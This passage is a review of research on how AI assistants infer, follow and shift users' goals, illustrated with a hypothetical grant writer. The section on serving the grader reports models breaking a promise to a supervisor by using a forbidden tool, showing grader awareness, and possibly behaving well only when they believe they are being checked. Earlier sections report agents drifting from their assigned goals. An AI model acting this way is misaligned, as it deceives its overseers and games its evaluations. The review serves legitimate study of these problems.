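If Ines has told the assistant what she intends, the assistant could predict her choices from that. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Words or Deeds?*, using a game in which 42 people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an AI opponent or exploit it. The players could talk to the opponent before each choice. Eight language models later predicted the players' choices, with and without access to the conversations.

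In rounds where someone had announced a decision, reading the conversation raised the models' accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when people did what they had said, but fell from 65% to 17% when people didn't. When people announced a choice they had not made earlier in that game, the models estimated a 69% chance that they would follow through, but people did so 40% of the time.

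These players could gain by misleading their opponent, whereas Ines has no reason to mislead her assistant. Still, she might say on Monday that she will open with the failed experiment, but then accept the usual essay at midnight on Friday. If the assistant correctly predicted this and based its draft on the prediction, it would write the usual essay on Monday.

### Choosing a goal when nobody sets one

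People sometimes let the assistant choose the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals people and models choose in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to attempt, chooses its ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some potions need two ingredients and some need four, and a few recipes help with others. Players had 144 turns with no reward for learning any particular recipe, followed by a surprise test on all of them.

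The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. People usually explored, learned recipes gradually and then practised them in turn, though individuals varied a lot. GPT-5 and Qwen3 tended to find a recipe that worked and keep making it. They succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their scores fell in the surprise test. Claude and Centaur did worse than people for most of the game.

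Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It chose easy and hard potions in proportions similar to people's and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs varied less than people did. Every model differed more from the person most similar to it than people differed from their own closest match. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as student participants, made little difference. The conclusions stayed the same when GPT-5.4 later played the original on-screen version.

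None of the models had any information about a particular player, so the study can't show how well a personalised model would choose, only how a model might choose when a person's records don't cover the decision. If Ines asked her assistant to pick her next research question, it might favour one that is easy to finish, and it might give her rivals the same advice.

### Following a goal that changes

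An assistant that starts with the right goal still has to notice when Ines changes it. For *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built tests of this from existing tasks with known answers. They treated each task as what the user wants at the end of a conversation, then worked backwards to invent the earlier requests. For example, if the final task is to book a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might start by searching for restaurants in New York. Later the user changes the area to Brooklyn, mentions being vegan, and switches from searching to booking. Because the conversation always ends at the original task, the original answer key still works.

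In the main test, each conversation contained two newly revealed details, two revised details and two switches to a new task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right when it received the whole task at once, followed by the percentage when the request evolved.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
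| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

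The zeros for software repair partly reflect the rules of the test. Each model could take 100 actions per turn, such as opening a file, except DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which could take 200. Models like GPT 5.1 used up their actions exploring. Newer models coped much better with software repair, but GPT 5.5 lost slightly more on maths than GPT 5.1 did. Stronger models released since then may do better.

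Switching to a new task usually lowered scores the most. Two switches reduced GPT 5.5's maths score from 99% to 87.5%, while two revised details reduced it only to 97%.

Some of the errors came from losing track of what the user wanted. When asked to describe the user's current request after each turn of a maths conversation, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time with two revisions but only 82% with two switches. But losing track does not explain all the errors. In database tasks with switches, restating the user's current wishes at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, so even with a correct statement of the goal, it did worse than the 80% it scored when the whole task came at once. This could be a failure to hold the goal in the sense used earlier, or the old requests might just have made the task harder.

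The user in these conversations is scripted, and its goals change at set points. The test can therefore measure whether a model keeps up with a person's changing goals, but the scripted user can't adapt its goals to the model, as Ines may have done.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

Ines might also keep the same goal while the assistant gradually stops pursuing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested models by having them manage a simulated share portfolio with a set goal, such as reducing carbon emissions. News stories and emails then pushed them towards another goal, such as profit, without any instruction to change. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without that pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares without pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

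All four models drifted to some extent. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it without emphasis, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a more explicit prompt in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and newer models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let the older GPT-4o-mini drift and had a newer model take over, with the whole history in its prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments.

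In one version, most of the newer models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. In another, the researchers replaced the goal in the instructions with its opposite partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one.

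An assistant that takes over Ines's files from an older one would be in a similar position. It might be told that she wants to open with the failed experiment, while the folder contains ten essays that open with the problem. The experiments suggest that some models would follow the essays over the instructions. But the effect depends heavily on the setting, and Menon and colleagues saw different patterns in a simulated emergency room.

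### Serving the person or the grader

An assistant could resist all this pressure and still pursue something other than Ines's goal. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do what users want, or to do whatever it predicts will earn a high score from the automated grader that rates its outputs. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then calculated:

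gap = R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A)

Here R is how often a copy does A. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than users, and a negative gap means the reverse. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

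They then applied it to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, whether the conflict was with users or with OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. In conflicts between users and leadership, the side the checkpoints took changed much less.

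The largest effect involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. With those preferences swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

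These checkpoints are not the o3 that people used, and o3 is now an old model. But Højmark and colleagues also describe signs of the same tendency in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

An observer could test Ines's assistant in the same way, by giving it opposite beliefs about what Ines likes and what raters like, then seeing which belief the draft follows. Stating both preferences in the prompt would be easier, but the result would be harder to trust. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style. An assistant that did this might write the essay Ines wanted whenever it thought someone was checking.

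## Checking whether people have changed what they ask for

A model could pass all these tests because Ines has changed to suit it. Her requests are the easiest place to look for such a change, since the assistant's logs already contain them. But her requests can change while her goals stay the same. She may have found a better way to word her requests, or she may bring new tasks because the assistant has made them easier.

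### New wording for the same goal

Researchers can give people a fixed goal to see how much their wording can change while the goal stays the same. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people use an image generator to copy a picture. Each person made at least ten attempts, and the closest copies earned a bonus. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

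People using DALL-E 3 copied a target picture more closely than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts when they had the better model. Participants were trying to match the picture throughout, so a change in how Ines words her requests after an update is weak evidence that she wants something new.

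### Habits in chat logs

Outside experiments, people seem to adapt their wording much less. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users of WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations.

The study separated phrasing from content in the first message of each session. An earlier dataset had already divided the messages into the task, any background material, any role the user gave the model, and the remaining words. If Ines typed "Can you help me write an essay on why my research matters?", the essay would be the task and "Can you help me" would be the phrasing. Software then turned each part into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A task or phrasing counted as new if its numbers were far enough from those of everything the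 user had written before.

Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two every three sessions, but they mostly stopped phrasing their requests in new ways within about five sessions. The formulas that Zhu and colleagues fitted predict that a typical user would have brought about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth session and phrased them in only three or four ways.

People also tended to keep using the phrases they started with. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for those who had not. Across 13 words and phrases, later use was between 5.7 and 49.4 times as common among people who had used the phrase early. The same ratio for an arbitrary letter of the alphabet was 2.2.

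People who say "please" in early use also tend to say it later, which could mean that first attempts set their habits, or just that polite people are polite throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for the second explanation with a statistical model that gave each user a personal baseline, and early use still predicted later use. But saying "please" early on is a sign of a high baseline, so the model can't fully separate the two explanations.

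The differences between users' messages also stayed about the same as users gained experience. If users had been learning the phrasing that works best with the model, their messages should have grown more alike. Most of the stable phrasing therefore looks more like personal habit than adaptation to the model.

A new model could disrupt these habits. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 about as much as a beginner's messages differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration. But these people chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a different kind of task, which can also affect phrasing.

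The logs, which cover April 2023 to May 2024, contain no user feedback, so they can't show why anyone kept a habit. Zhu and colleagues make no claim about causes. A person who stuck to one phrasing may have been happy with the results or may never have found a better one.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found similarly persistent habits among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed people who appeared in the logs between April and September 2024 and had not used the service in the previous three months. Over that period, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all users' tasks, and requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%.

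Individual users changed much less than the user population as a whole. The complexity of their messages, for example, rose by 6–10%, about a third of the change in the whole population over the same period. The larger trends came mostly from new users who arrived with different habits, so differences between the April and September logs mostly reflect changes in who was asking. Heavy users also brought more complex tasks from the beginning, so practice does not explain most of the difference between them and light users.

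Both studies find that users' habits persist, but they differ on whether the range of tasks narrows. Copilot users pursued roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first, whereas the users Zhu and colleagues studied kept adding tasks. However, the studies measured range differently. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects, so someone who asked for a poem about a different animal every day would add nothing by their count but might add a new task each day by Zhu and colleagues' count.

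The two groups of users also differ. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users and that some WildChat messages look automated.

The Copilot users may have narrowed their tasks because they had finished trying things out, or because they had learned what the assistant did badly. The logs don't show whether they gave up on the other tasks or did them elsewhere. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, so Ines could change a lot without affecting the overall result.

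### Instructions to AI and to colleagues

People also adjust their wording to what they think the reader can do. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take months, such as planning a home renovation, and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system.

Briefs written for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for a human colleague averaged 175. All 16 participants gave the AI detailed instructions about what to produce, half told it where to look for information, and many told it when to stop and check in. They gave the colleague a goal and mostly left the method open. One participant gave the AI written permission to "explore as broadly and widely as you see fit", but no participant felt a colleague needed such permission.

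Participants expected AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One assumed that it would "just steamroll right ahead" unless told when to stop. Both briefs described the same project and came from the same one-hour session, so the differences between them reflect beliefs about the reader, not a change of goal. If Ines writes a long, precise prompt, it may only be because she doesn't trust the assistant to fill in the gaps.

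Still, writing instructions this way could later change a person's goal. Someone who has to list every output before work begins has to make decisions she might have left open with a colleague. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because nobody carried out the briefs. Its participants were experienced AI users from a single institution who had models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind. People may trust newer models enough to give them less detail.

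### Steering with assistance

When people adapt to an assistant, software that infers their goals from their behaviour can go wrong. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, studied this in robots that a person and a program steer together. The program guesses the person's goal from their steering and adds its own correction:

motion = γ × person's input + (1 − γ) × program's correction

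The person has full control at γ = 1, while at γ = 0 the program does all the steering and uses the person's input only to guess the goal. To make that guess, such programs usually assume stationarity, meaning that people steer the same way with assistance as without it.

Aronson and Short tested this assumption with 24 people playing a computer game in which they moved a ball to pop bubbles. Each person played with γ at 1, 0.5 and 0, always with the same aim. With γ at 0.5, ten people described steering in a general direction and leaving the fine aiming to the program, compared with three when they had full control (γ at 1). With γ at 0, ten described pressing keys more or less at random. The players' recorded keystrokes also changed direction less as the assistance increased. The program still used every keystroke to infer which bubble they wanted, even though some of them had stopped aiming.

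In a second experiment, 30 people steered a robot arm towards one of two cups of sweets while the program pulled it towards places with no cup. With γ at 0.5, they picked up a cup in 35% of their first four attempts. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, although more than half had an easier setting for the last four. They did slightly better with practice.

People had to steer against the program to succeed. For example, if the cup is straight ahead and the program pulls left, the person steers right to keep the arm on course. A program that assumes stationarity then infers that she wants something on the right.

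These tasks were short and simple, and most participants were students, but the same mistake is possible with a writing assistant. Suppose Ines has learned that her assistant writes good problem summaries but bad personal stories. She might ask it for a problem-first draft, then write the story of the failed experiment herself and put it at the top. From the log, she would seem to have chosen the kind of essay she was trying to avoid.

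### Tasks that people would not otherwise have done

A change in the tasks people bring might seem closer to a change in their goals. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This work included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs to badly organised code.

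The figure is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of this work "no one would have done" without Claude. They also had to imagine what would have happened without Claude, and their answers were not anonymous to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Even if the estimate is right, the time AI saves could explain it without any change in goals. An engineer who has wanted a dashboard for years, but not enough to work on it for a week, will build one when it takes an hour. Staff said that some exploratory work would not have been worth doing by hand. It may also be that people who enjoy starting new projects use AI most, and keen users were probably more likely to answer the survey.

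Logs of AI use can also leave out the work people care about most. The more exciting a task seemed to one Anthropic employee, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. If Ines worked the same way, her assistant might see a lot of budget tables but none of the writing that mattered to her.

Programmers might also be choosing languages and libraries (collections of ready-made code) because models handle them well. Anthropic's staff say they now take on work they used to avoid, such as user interfaces and databases, but this does not show that anyone gave up a language they preferred.

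Even if programmers did switch languages, it could be a sensible way to save time, since they would have fewer of the assistant's mistakes to fix. A simple comparison between AI users and other programmers could also mislead, because the AI users may already have preferred the popular languages that models know best. A better study would follow the same programmers from before they adopted AI and record both what they were trying to build and which language they used.

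### Topics that scientists choose

For a scientist, a research topic can be part of the goal. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), looked at 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They gave each paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread from their centre. The typical batch of AI papers spread 4.63% less than the typical batch of other papers.

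AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, so scientists may have a strong incentive to work in those areas.

Most of these papers used older methods of data analysis, not assistants built on language models. Scientists could be choosing methods that need large datasets because they already have the data, with no change in what they want to find out. The study compared the topics of AI papers with those of other papers. It did not follow individual scientists' topics before and after they adopted AI, so people who already worked on data-rich topics may have been more likely to use it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

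The release of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, allows a better comparison than one between scientists who chose AI and those who didn't. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* explains that predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available almost overnight in July 2021. So researchers can compare proteins that gained a lot from the release with proteins that gained little.

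Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift towards less-studied topics, with basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rising by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found the opposite shift in laboratory work on protein structures, towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. For proteins that usable predictions fully covered, scientists deposited 41% more experimental structures in a public database, and follow-up deposits on proteins they had already studied rose by 64%.

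Both results could be right, because Hill and Stein looked at research that builds on protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans looked at the experiments that determine them. Either way, AlphaFold2 made some proteins much easier to study. If Ines switched to one of them, she might be looking for the same cure by an easier route, or she might have given up the question that first interested her.

### Evidence that someone has dropped a goal

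Suppose an essay about the failed experiment is worth 10 to Ines but takes 6 units of effort, while a problem-first essay is worth 7 and takes 1. Her net gain is 4 from the first and 6 from the second, so she asks for the problem-first essay even though she would rather have the other one.

Now suppose a better assistant can write either essay for 1 unit of effort. If her values are the same, the net gains are 9 and 6, and she goes back to the failed experiment. If that essay is now worth only 5 to her, the gains are 4 and 6, and she stays with the problem-first one. Making the two essays equally easy therefore lets us tell whether her values have changed, which we couldn't tell from her earlier requests.

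An observer would have to show Ines that the old option had become easy, since people with settled habits may never try it. One choice would not be enough, because she might pick the problem-first essay out of habit. Repeating the test at different times would be better, including when she moves to a new assistant and her routine is already changing.

What she asks for also depends on what she believes will work. If she avoids the failed experiment because she thinks panels dislike such stories, the observer could show her good evidence that panels fund them just as often. If she then returns to her original idea, she had changed her mind only about what works, not about what she wants.

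Even if she never opens with the failed experiment again, she may have dropped only a method. She opened with it so that panels would remember her question, and she might now use the last paragraph or an interview for that. The evidence that she had dropped the goal itself would be much stronger if she stopped trying by any means to make panels remember her question, including in work she does without the assistant, and no longer minded when they forgot it.

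The observer would also need evidence that she ever had the goal. One Anthropic engineer said, "I thought that I really enjoyed writing code", but had come to believe that the enjoyment came from what the code achieved. The engineer may have lost a goal, or may have realised that writing code had always been a means to something else. It would help to know whether the engineer, before using Claude, ever wrote code by hand when there was an easier way to get the same result.

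## Checking whether people have changed what they want

Requests are weak evidence of what someone wants, so researchers who study preference shifts usually ask people about their opinions, values or choices before and after they use an AI system. People also change for other reasons, so a good study includes a comparison group that uses a different system or none. The timing of the last measurement also matters. Ines may prefer problem-first essays a minute after reading one just because it is on her mind, but if she still prefers them months later, with no draft in front of her, what she wants has probably changed. Most experiments so far took their last measurement within minutes of people using the system.

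### Who introduces the details of a goal

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool that traces where the details of a goal came from within a single conversation. CoTrace treats a goal as an outcome, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, together with requirements that someone could check one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model breaks the conversation into actions, lists the requirements and rates how strongly each action influenced each requirement. The software then adds up these scores separately for the user and the assistant.

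An influence on a requirement can be direct or indirect. Suppose Ines had responded to the first draft by asking for fewer statistics about the disease. Her request would have introduced that requirement directly, and the draft would have influenced it indirectly, because she thought of it only when she saw the statistics.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, assistants accounted for 11–26% of the influence on goals and for nearly all the work of carrying them out. Assistants rarely set the overall outcome but had more influence on individual requirements, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the assistant's influence, 60% were reactions to something the assistant had produced, such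 as a draft.

Agents act more independently than chat assistants, but they had less influence on people's goals. In academic writing, agents introduced 5% of the requirements, compared with 33% for chat assistants. Agents also introduced a smaller share in data analysis and planning. But these agents used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may take more initiative.

People may not notice how much an assistant contributes. When ten people saw CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. Some of them may simply have deferred to the tool, but the result is still a reason not to rely on Ines's own account of whose idea the essay was.

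An assistant can introduce a detail without changing what a person wants, because the person may have wanted it already or may not care about it. CoTrace would also miss the most important influence on Ines if it analysed only her second application. It would attribute the problem-first opening to her, because the draft that suggested it came from a conversation two months earlier.

### Choices after talking to a chatbot

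Many people worry that sycophantic assistants push users further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Each person faced ten of these decisions and first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

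The researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards giving little give $2 on average, and people who lean towards giving a lot give $6. If they give $2.50 and $5.50 on average after a chat, the gap has shrunk from $4 to $3, so their choices have converged.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought the two sides' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). By a fairly lenient statistical standard, choices converged in 10 of the 30 tasks and diverged in only one. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to make choices diverge. The more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence, but it did not leave people significantly further apart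 than having no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann think choices converged mainly because people learned something. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and choices converged more when it stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Someone who wants the right answer and gets closer to it has not changed goals. Conlon and Schwardmann also recorded each choice only once, soon after the chat, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have chosen the same way a week later.

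### Opinions after writing with suggestions

Several experiments have tested whether people adopt an opinion after writing with an assistant that favours it. The best-known early one is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Waldron reports that those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to agree with that side in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

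*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, involving 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some had no help, some saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of the tests as they typed, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This last comparison is less reliable, because people who refuse suggestions may differ in other ways from those who don't.

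The second experiment recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before they wrote about them. The opinions of people who wrote with biased suggestions shifted towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not. Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote and others learned of it immediately afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

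*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. Suggestions appear while a writer is working out what to say, and they affect which ideas feel natural to pursue next. The writer still feels in control, which makes the suggestions easier to accept. The paper does not claim to establish cause and effect. Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations, including that people infer their opinions from what they have just written.

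In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant an opinion. They measured the effects soon after people finished writing, so the effects may have faded later.

People can also accept an assistant's text without coming to agree with it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote about their political opinions and were then asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of those were minor. The paragraphs may have been accurate, or people may have settled for something close enough, as Ines did at midnight.

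### Values one task later

An assistant might also shift people's priorities without taking a side, by affecting what they consider. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this and then checked whether the effect lasted beyond the task.

Their 200 American participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where they and their partner preferred to live. After each dilemma, participants answered a third of the 57-item values questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for personalisation. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked for up to ten minutes to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text restating the considerations in the dilemma.

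The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to their own interests, such as achievement and independence, compared with social concerns, such as security and the welfare of others. They then compared the groups:

effect = change in the chatbot group − change in the reading group

On a six-point scale, the effect immediately after the conversation was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. All three groups went from giving slightly more weight to social concerns to giving slightly more to personal ones. After the third dilemma, the effects were between −0.06 and 0.08, too close to zero to count as a difference.

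Nearly all of the temporary change came from people rating achievement and power as more important. Their reported concern for others fell little, except in comparison with the values that had risen. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain some of the effect.

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values or advice became more alike. People who liked their chatbot more were not significantly more likely to shift. But what people wrote shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. So the assistant affected what they wrote, even though its effect on their reported values soon disappeared.

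A system that tries to change people's minds may have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. If the same is true of essays, an assistant that argued for problem-first essays would be more likely to change Ines's mind than one that just wrote them.

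### Five days of advice

Longer studies can show whether small changes build up. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One remembered nothing between days, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

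People felt slightly closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and more useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. The chatbot without memory could not learn about its users from one day to the next, but they found it more useful over time too. The daily change of topic may have contributed, but most of the increase probably came from people getting used to the chatbot. Familiarity could also explain the rising satisfaction that Xuan and colleagues reported for their personalised assistant.

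Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they thought they had disclosed, how many impossible suggestions they accepted, or whether they regretted sharing information. But after the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take advice than the control group. Willingness then rose in all groups. The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference may have come from its extra instructions about how to personalise.

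Akbulut and colleagues also measured how comfortable people were asking others for advice. By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The researchers report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking humans, while the survey group stayed as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. They suggest that a chatbot working from a survey seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, but this is a guess. The study also had no group without AI, and spending five days thinking about difficult relationships might make people less comfortable asking others for advice, whoever they discuss those relationships with.

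### Whom people turn to for support

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether talking to an AI about feelings makes people more likely to choose one again. In two of their four studies, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

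Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this difference seems to come from people in the second group becoming more willing to talk to a human. Among the people in the final analysis, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in that group, and rose only slightly, from about 68% to 70.1%, among those who had talked to an AI. The questions before and after were worded slightly differently, so this comparison is rough.

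People rated the AI conversations more highly than the human ones mainly when they had wanted to talk to an AI. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. People's expectations therefore affected their satisfaction even when the assistant behaved the same way.

The fourth study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, is better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

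| Subject of the conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels, the increase in choosing an AI was still larger in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger drop in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

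A month of daily use did not change people's preferences when they talked about non-personal subjects. This is consistent with the DeepMind study, where ratings rose in every group, because everyone in that study discussed their relationships. A person who uses an assistant only for grant essays may not become more inclined to confide in it.

The study analyzed only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who kept up their daily conversations and completed the surveys. It measured what people said they would do and did not check whom they later turned to. Most people in every group still said they would choose a human.

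Other evidence on emotional use is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment from 2024 in which 89 people used an AI system daily for social and emotional purposes and 60 carried on as normal. The first group reported more attachment to the AI, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study with twelve sessions that found the effects named in the title.

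### Goals that people write and goals that AI writes

Only one of the longer experiments examined personal goals directly. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The other half retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

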